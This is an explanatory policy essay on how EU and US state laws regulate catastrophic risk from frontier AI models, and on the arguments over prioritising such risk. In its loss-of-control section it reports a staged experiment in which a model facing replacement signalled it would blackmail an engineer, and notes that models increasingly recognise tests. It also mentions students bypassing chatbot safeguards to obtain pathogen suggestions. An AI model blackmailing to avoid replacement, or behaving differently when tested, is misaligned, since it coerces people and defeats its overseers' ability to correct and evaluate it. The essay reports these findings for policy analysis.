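# Accounting for catastrophic risks from frontier models in the rules for general-purpose AI

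## Catastrophic risk, general-purpose models and the laws in force

A general-purpose AI model is a single program that can do many tasks, such as translating text, answering questions and writing software. A few companies build the most capable models, and the European Union and several American states have written rules for those companies. Much of this law concerns catastrophic risk, the risk that a model contributes to mass deaths or to enormous property damage (more than $1 billion in the laws of California and Illinois). Most of the evidence for harm on that scale comes from tests, modelling and argument. The same models are already involved in fraud, discrimination and invasions of privacy, so lawmakers have to decide how to weigh possible catastrophes against these existing harms.

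### Models, developers and compute

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, calls a model general-purpose if it is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and if others can build it into their own products. A chatbot is a product built on a model, and the same model may also run a tutoring service, a coding tool and a bank's help desk. The main reason to regulate models as well as products is that a flaw or a dangerous ability in a model can turn up in everything that depends on it.

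The company that trains a model is its developer. EU law uses the term "provider" for the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, which is usually but not always the developer. Training a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

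A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the numbers to reduce them. Each step of arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of these operations is the model's training compute. Legislators have to specify which operations count toward this total. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes the computing that developers use for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of refining a model after its first training run.

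A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so which models qualify keeps changing. *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gave as examples OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Legislatures cannot amend statutes that often, so the laws use thresholds based on training compute. The American states set theirs at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and perhaps a weakening one, as Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing while the model is in use.

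### Routes to mass harm, and harms already here

Until now, anyone who wanted to kill many people has needed expertise or has had to recruit people who had it. The fear about deliberate misuse is that a model could supply that expertise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students tested whether chatbots could help people without specialised training create a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the students had bypassed the safeguards and had a list of four candidates, with explanations of how a person might obtain and spread them. Nobody in the class made anything, so the exercise does not show whether a novice could turn instructions into a working weapon. Bengio and colleagues still found it hard to say how far material barriers hold novices back. Several developers nevertheless added safeguards to models they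 released in 2025, because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

The relevant risk for rule-writers is marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what search engines and other earlier technologies already posed. The working group of academics that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened to advise on frontier models recommended that policymakers centre their reasoning on it.

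There is stronger real-world evidence for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that acts with limited human oversight) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, and Bengio and colleagues were uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more.

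Loss of control, which can occur without anyone intending harm, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way of regaining it. In an experiment with Claude 4, an Anthropic model, researchers let the model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an extramarital affair. The model signalled that it would blackmail the engineer. Because the researchers had staged the scenario, the result is evidence of what a model may try under pressure, but not that a model could escape. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control, but they relied on research published before December 2025. They also cautioned that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, which makes reassuring results less reliable. By August 2026, the European Commission counted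 AI acting outside human control among the risks that had recently drawn public attention (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

A model can cause a large accident even if nobody misuses it and it stays under human control. Suppose that most hospitals in a country use products based on one model, and that the model gives wrong advice about a common combination of drugs. Those hospitals would then all make the same mistake in the same week. The California committee warns of this kind of dependence on a few models in healthcare and finance. The American state laws would mostly not cover such an accident, because they tie catastrophe to weapons, unsupervised criminal conduct and evasion of control.

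Present harms look different from catastrophic risks, chiefly because they have identifiable victims. In early 2024 New Hampshire opened a criminal investigation into AI-generated phone calls that impersonated President Biden. Other people have lost money to scams using cloned voices, been depicted in fake sexual images or suffered from biased decisions. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, most American state laws on AI address harms of this kind, especially bias and discrimination. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of scams and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The line between present and catastrophic harm is also blurry. Malware that a model helps to write may cost a small firm a week's trade, while similar help with an attack on a power grid could contribute to a disaster.

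The phrase "systemic risk" also causes trouble because two widely used documents define it differently. The AI Act uses it for a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk significantly affects the EU market, through either the models' reach or harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread at scale through products that depend on the models. The European Commission's examples include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, risks to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase for risks that result from widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy, such as the loss of jobs or of people's ability to make informed choices.

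A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen poses a systemic risk under the Act, whereas Bengio and colleagues classify the same case as malicious use. A fall in demand for young writers is a systemic risk by their definition but is not on the Commission's list. The EU term is also broader than catastrophic risk as the American states define it, because the Act's definition does not specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage.

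### Accountability and trust

A company is accountable for a risk when it has a duty to deal with it, somebody can check whether it has done so, and breaking the duty has a consequence. In the first year of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the consequence was missing. From 2 August 2025, providers of the most advanced models had to notify the Commission of them and to assess and reduce their systemic risks, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone who failed to. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that its powers to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, impose fines and have a model withdrawn began on 2 August 2026.

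In the meantime the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers signed the voluntary Code of Practice and are implementing it. A duty without a penalty therefore has some value, but it works only on willing companies, and rule-writers have to plan for unwilling ones too.

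For the purpose of rules, trusting a company means relying on it because it has a duty, someone checks that it meets that duty, and it faces consequences if it doesn't. People may also rely on a company because they like it or have no alternative, but neither is a good reason. California's working group drew this lesson from the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers also know more about their models' capabilities and risks than outsiders do. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the group's leaders summed up their approach as "trust but verify". Steve Wimmer, an adviser at the Transparency Coalition, made a similar case for the Illinois bill in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, saying it "replaces blind trust with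 verifiable disclosure".

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, forbids materially false statements about it and protects employees who report dangers. It sets no specific standard for the published methods, and legislators dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits, starting in 2030, to meet objections to the bill. Much of the checking depends on whistleblowers, incident reports and people who read the published documents closely.

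### The main laws

The EU AI Act, which dates from 2024, is the broadest of the laws and covers both present harms and systemic risks. The voluntary Code of Practice followed on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission, it offers providers a way to show compliance that involves less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The rules behind the Code have been enforceable since 2 August 2026.

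California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to put safeguards in place before training, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected, among other things, that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

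In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites this episode among the risks of frontier models, but the system was a specialised tool of a kind that rules for frontier models do not cover.

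On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a much narrower law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must issue a report with each new model. Every frontier developer must tell the state about critical safety incidents.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the act close to SB 53 and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect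 on 1 January 2027. Many descriptions of it from 2025 are wrong about the version that will apply, particularly about which companies it covers and how large the penalties are.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. Most of the act tracks California's law, but it also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, the kind of check that California had taken out. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other state requires such an audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

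### An invented developer, and the decisions in order

A hypothetical case shows what these rules demand. A developer with $800 million in annual revenue sells access to one frontier model in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. The model has 400 billion active parameters, which are those used to process any one piece of text (many large models use only a minority of their parameters at a time). The company trained it on 100 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model divides text. Anyone can estimate the training compute from the numbers of active parameters and tokens, and both the estimate and the revenue are high enough to bring the company under the heaviest duties in all four places.

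In December 2026 this developer already has duties in the EU and California. On 1 January 2027 New York's act starts to apply, and Illinois requires the developer to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. On 1 January 2028 it must have a safety framework that meets Illinois's requirements and begin its yearly audits.

Anyone drafting rules for frontier model developers first has to decide whether catastrophic risk needs its own rules, and whether those should come before rules on present harms or alongside them. The drafter then has to define a catastrophe, because the choice of which models and companies to cover depends on what harm the rules are meant to prevent. The next step is to decide how much risk is acceptable, which California's legislators largely skipped by letting each company define its own thresholds. It makes sense to settle what companies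 must write in their safety frameworks, and who outside the company checks it, only after these decisions. Incident reports and whistleblower protections follow, to help identify problems the checks miss. Powers to stop a model come next, then penalties and liability.

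## Arguments for and against putting catastrophic risks first

Putting catastrophic risk first means giving it priority for scarce resources, such as a legislature's time, a regulator's specialist staff and the amount of regulation that companies will accept without strong resistance. A state can write separate rules for catastrophic risks without giving them this priority. Supporters of priority argue that a catastrophe would be extremely harmful and that the usual ways of controlling companies would work poorly against one. Few opponents deny how bad a catastrophe would be, but they mostly doubt that one is likely or that the proposed remedies would work.

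### Why catastrophes might come first

The simplest argument for putting catastrophic risks first is the size of the potential harm. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers at the agency estimated the actual risk at nearer 1 in 100. On the night before the launch, managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather.

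The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), gave political reasons for special precautions against worst cases. He argued that people often fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Some advocates also appeal to the interests of future generations. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), advised governments not to rely on that argument, because acting on it consistently would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which voters would reject. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only the present generation, already justifies spending far more than governments do.

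A separate argument for putting catastrophic risks first is that some harms are irreversible. Most safety rules come from accidents. Carmakers and regulators have had over a century to develop their standards, and they could learn from crashes because each one killed only a few people. As Price points out, novel risks don't allow this kind of trial and error. A society that could not recover from a catastrophe could not apply what it learned. For irreversible harms, Sunstein borrows the idea of an "option" from finance. He proposes that regulators who don't know how likely or how large a harm is should take measures that keep it possible to prevent the harm later. Delaying the publication of a model's weights would be one such measure, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

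However, irreversibility supports priority much more strongly for the worst disasters in the legal category than for the rest. The threshold in California and Illinois is roughly $1 billion in property damage, a loss that societies recover from after a bad storm.

Another argument for putting catastrophic risks first is that lawsuits cannot fully deter them. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, but no company can lose more than it has. The hypothetical developer with $800 million in annual revenue could not pay for $1 billion of damage out of a year's income. If a court valued each life at $10 million, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, or 12,500 times that revenue. Once the damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, the threat of larger ones gives it no further reason to be careful, so the state has to act before the harm occurs.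 The best reply is that lawsuits also fail against many present harms. Someone turned down for a job by a biased system may never find out about the bias, and may have lost too little to interest a lawyer. Catastrophe is therefore the clearest case, but the argument favours preventive rules wherever lawsuits fail.

The last argument for priority is practical. Only a handful of companies train the leading models, while a regulator fighting AI-assisted fraud faces an enormous number of fraudsters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. For nearly all the risks, the typical expert rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible, and gave governments and regulators similarly high ratings. The researchers reason that one safeguard in a model can reduce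 many risks at once. They add that companies may not build it in unprompted, because a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone benefits.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that the developer is the right place to intervene. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity, whose effects people can steer. They argue that a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so email filters, secure browsers and staff training are better defences against phishing. In the same way, they would stop bioweapons by screening orders for dangerous materials. The argument is convincing for phishing, where each request looks innocent, but less so for weapons, where the request itself can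 reveal the user's intent. Rules could also require safeguards in the model alongside the screening of orders.

### Comparing a certain harm with an unlikely one

Suppose faulty AI advice in a country's hospitals is certain to kill 1,000 people every year, and there is also a 0.1% chance each year of an AI-assisted disaster that would kill one million. The disaster's expected harm is its probability multiplied by the number of deaths, or 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year. On this measure, the two problems are equally large.

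Whether to put catastrophic risks first depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. The last column of the table shows what a rule would achieve if it cut that probability by a twentieth.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths a year | Compared with 1,000 certain deaths | Expected deaths the rule prevents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | Ten times as many | 500 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Equal | 50 |
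| 0.01% | 100 | A tenth | 5 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 | A thousandth | 0.05 |

Which rule to write first depends on how much harm each rule would prevent, not on the total size of the harm. If a rule on medical AI would prevent 30% of the hospital deaths, or 300 a year, the catastrophe rule in the table would match it at a yearly chance of disaster of 0.6%, six times the level at which the two harms are equal. If the catastrophe rule could instead halve the risk, a yearly chance of 0.06% would be enough. Advocates of putting catastrophic risks first tend to argue about the first column, but there is little evidence about how much any rule for frontier models reduces the chance of a disaster, and a tenfold error in that reduction matters as much as a tenfold error in the probability.

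The same calculation can be done in money. At $10 million for each death prevented, somewhat below the values American agencies use, halving a 0.1% risk prevents 500 expected deaths and is worth $5 billion a year. Reducing the risk by a twentieth is worth $500 million. Either benefit might justify requiring a few companies to test their models, but the smaller one would not justify a rule that costs the economy billions.

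Expected value also ignores who dies and how quickly. The hospital deaths might be mostly among patients of poor hospitals that bought the cheapest product. A government that knows about those deaths and does nothing wrongs those patients, and tolerating a small risk to everyone does not wrong people in the same way. In favour of putting catastrophic risks first, a million deaths in one year are probably worse than 1,000 deaths a year for a thousand years, because hospitals, food supplies and governments would fail too.

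It is also hard to see whether a rule has prevented a disaster. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, there is a 99% chance that ten years pass without it even if there is no rule. A minister who reduces that risk therefore has little to show voters at the next election, while one who cuts hospital deaths can point to the figures.

### Whether anyone knows the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this way of deciding. They argue that a well-founded probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so the estimates are personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. A disagreement that large can reverse the result in the table.

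A campaigner who can't defend a higher probability can still strengthen the case by imagining a larger disaster. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) states the reasoning that even a slight reduction in the risk of an extremely large loss is enormously valuable, despite the loss's very low probability. At one chance in a million per year, a disaster that kills all eight billion people counts as 8,000 expected deaths a year, easily enough to put it ahead of hospitals. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks the mathematician Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising him a reward large enough to outweigh his doubts.

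Price accepts this is a fair objection to his rule when the probabilities are tiny, but replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are very far from tiny. He also points out that the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to support them. Decision-makers often have only rough expert judgement, and when doing nothing is one of the options, they can't avoid choosing.

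The two sides also disagree about what kind of uncertainty this is. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could show that it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also classify catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning an AI system doing enormous damage by acting against its developer's or user's intent. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, rejects setting such risks aside. The asteroid example partly supports that reply, since a 2% chance of impact would have been a good reason to prepare while astronomers kept measuring.

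Narayanan and Kapoor are confident partly because of how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail in some minor job long before anyone gave it an important one. That argument has weakened as models have become better at recognising tests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, adds that events have falsified, or soon will falsify, some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

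A deeper disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing one is so dangerous. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Price treats AI catastrophe like a possible heart attack and puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss it. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning is closer to the court's. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Which comparison fits depends on what the rule demands. Requiring a company to test its model and report the results is like ordering a heart scan, while forbidding it to release the model is closer to a conviction. Price's argument shows that catastrophic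 risk deserves attention even at low probabilities, but not that any particular restriction is justified.

### What 272 experts estimated

The study by Saeri and colleagues is one of the few to quantify many AI risks side by side. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of the 24 risks in which they claimed expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual and then that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

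Harm counted as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of reaching that level. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception, persuasion and cyberattack as well as help with weapons. With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%:

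- dangerous capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- power centralisation (11%)

All 24 stayed above 5%.

The 21.5% covers more than the chance of a million deaths within five years, because the top level of the scale included ten kinds of harm, among them the worldwide collapse of democracy, a total surveillance state and economic collapse. If it referred only to a million deaths, it would imply a yearly chance of nearly 5%, or about 47,000 expected deaths a year, which would settle the argument about priority. But an expert who expected a $150 billion cyberattack in which nobody died could put it in the same level as a pandemic. At $10 million a life, a million deaths are worth a hundred times the $100 billion threshold, so the thresholds for deaths and financial losses were not equivalent. Saeri and colleagues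 acknowledge this, and note that "authoritarian lock-in" might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

The results also depend on which experts took part. The team could track 826 of its invitations, and 163 of those people (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew, so 120 people rated dangerous capabilities and only 34 rated environmental harm. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America. The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) reflects variation within this panel and does not account for how its members were selected.

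Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though for a much larger disaster, of some 800 million deaths. The two sets of figures therefore don't contradict each other, but they do show how much estimates depend on who is asked and which outcome they are asked about.

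The comparisons between risks are perhaps more useful than the percentages, but they also need care. The top five risks had almost the same average severity, from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale, and false information was among them. Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigation (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation) are not what the American laws on frontier models mean by catastrophe. A legislator who cites this study as a reason to put weapons and loss of control first has to explain why the same experts' worries about unemployment and concentrated power should wait. The researchers deliberately left the mitigation measures vague, so a fall from 21.5% to 12% is not an estimate of what any actual law would achieve.

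### Who suffers the harm, and who gains from the rules

The argument for putting present harms first does not depend on probabilities, because these harms are certain. They also often fall on people who can do little about them, such as a person whose loan application an automated system wrongly rejects. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, observes that Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism does not extend to laws on harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, which can be justified without a forecast.

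The strongest answer is that powerless people would suffer in a catastrophe too. In the Delphi study, users and members of the public were judged the most vulnerable group for nearly all the risks, including those from weapons. Many present harms are also already illegal. Fraud is a crime whether or not a model wrote the email, but before the recent laws, hardly any rule required developers to check whether their models could help make a pathogen. That is a good reason to write new rules for catastrophic risks, but it does not show that those rules should get the most money and staff, because existing laws against harms such as fraud don't help victims unless someone enforces them.

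Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, reject the ranking altogether. They argue that preventing harm from AI is one activity, whether the harm is bias or bioterrorism, and that each effort should stand or fall on its merits. In the example above, this means comparing the 300 deaths that the hospital rule prevents with the 50 that the catastrophe rule prevents, without first asking which category deserves priority. It is sound advice where such figures exist. Where they don't, a legislature still needs some way to divide its time. (A further complaint, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, is a claim about how politics works, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, have examined.)

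Another objection is that rules against catastrophe can help the companies they are supposed to control. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to nonproliferation, their term for attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on publishing weights. Large companies can afford licences more easily than new companies can. With fewer companies left, more products would share the flaws of the same few models. The researchers compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outsiders would also have the deep access to leading models that safety research needs.

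The reply is that this depends on the type of rule. Duties that apply only above a high threshold of compute or revenue exempt small competitors, and a duty to publish gives outsiders more information. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, which they expect to help however AI develops.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) says that a measure needs an unusually strong justification when it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, when it burdens people other than those who would do the harm, and when it bypasses the normal process of making law. By these tests, California's SB 53 is modest, since a legislature passed it and it mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable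 risk would have gone considerably further, though it too went through the legislature. An emergency order banning the publication of model weights would meet all three conditions.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their warning on the history of encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" that would give it access to encrypted data, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The precedent shows that a government can badly misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses, though not that every such technology is harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and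 that restricting access might help in the short run. But they estimate that publicly available models are only months behind the leading ones, and want governments to use those months to strengthen the likely targets.

### Disaster by accumulation

In all these arguments, a catastrophe is a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive view in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and also describes an accumulative view. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or irreversible decline. In the decisive view, a superintelligent system abruptly causes one of these outcomes. In the accumulative view, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until society collapses under a shock it could otherwise have survived.

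Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, surveillance is everywhere, and insecure household devices have given attackers a huge network of machines. None of these harms would count as catastrophic by itself, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe any news, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

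If this is right, present harms are an early stage of catastrophe, and a policy that neglects them to focus on the worst case makes that case more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a related argument using the idea of a risk factor, which may not destroy a society itself but makes its destruction by other means more likely. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. They argue that AI is already a risk factor, for instance when rivalry over the technology makes it harder for countries to cooperate.

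Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's societies are far more interdependent, as the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She agrees that the complexity is real, and says the answer is to monitor it and look for warning signs. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with her about where attention should go, but they think such risks, though extremely serious, are unlikely to end civilisation.

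The accumulative view has no better probabilities than the decisive one. The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment that could include almost any social problem, so it offers little help in choosing among them. Its final shock, a cyberattack on power grids, is also the kind of event that rules on catastrophic risk aim to prevent. The accumulative view is most useful to drafters in deciding who should monitor risks. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced development for decisive risks, and a network of sector regulators who share data on accumulating ones, much as financial regulators watch for instability across banks.

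### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Anyone who thinks the probability estimates are too weak to act on has to say how long policymakers should wait. Rules written early, on weak evidence, may turn out to be useless or harmful, but if policymakers wait for strong evidence, the harm may happen first. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the evidence dilemma.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned against setting the standard of proof too high, because this leads to systematic neglect of risks that are harder to document. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s also demanded more evidence as a delaying tactic. The paper concluded that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and listed 15 regulatory goals to that end.

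Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), defended the approach that Casper and his co-authors criticise, but recommended much the same first steps. They want policy both to follow from scientific evidence and to generate more of it, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting outside researchers who examine them. The two groups differ over what to do in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about rules based on speculation, while Casper and his co-authors worry more about companies that profit from delay. Since developers hold much of the relevant evidence, a legislature that waits for proof without requiring disclosure largely lets the companies decide when it can act.

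*Radical Optionality*, a paper on governing AI under deep uncertainty, proposes that governments build expertise and institutions now so that they can act later if needed. This resembles Sunstein's option, and as with any option, the state loses what it spent if the danger never comes.

A hypothetical example shows when legislators should wait for more research before adopting a rule. Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion a year and halve the risk of a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the rule is worth $5 billion a year if the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1%, and $500 million if it is 0.01%. If legislators think the two equally likely, the average benefit is $2.75 billion a year, so a year's delay loses a net $750 million on average. They should adopt the rule now, fund research at the same time, and repeal the rule if the risk proves to be the smaller one. If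 the rule cost $3 billion a year, they should wait for the research. Both conclusions assume that a year of research could settle the question. The case for adopting the rule now also assumes that legislators would repeal it even after companies, regulators and auditors had organised their work around it.

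## Whether the two concerns compete, and rules that cover both

Critics of rules on catastrophic risk often argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes. For example, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that when public debate is about whether some future system might escape human control, questions about data ownership, natural resources and the distribution of economic gains are "systematically pushed to the side". If so, a law on catastrophic risk indirectly harms people whom AI is already harming. A focus on catastrophe could reduce the public concern, money and lawmakers' time available for current harms, and there is much better evidence about the effect on public concern than about the other two.

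### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

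In the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, it should have lowered their ratings of those harms. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-value, corrected for testing many hypotheses, is roughly how often chance alone would produce a change at least that large. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

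| What people rated | Scale | February or May experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (p below 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

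Only the fall of 0.42 in May fits the distraction claim. The fall was less than 5% of the scale's range, narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which show that reading five headlines once did not consistently distract people from present problems. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

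Campaigners have found that catastrophe competes poorly with other concerns for public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans, which tested which messages would make them likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which matters here because the American laws on frontier models cover risks closer to these weapons than to human extinction.

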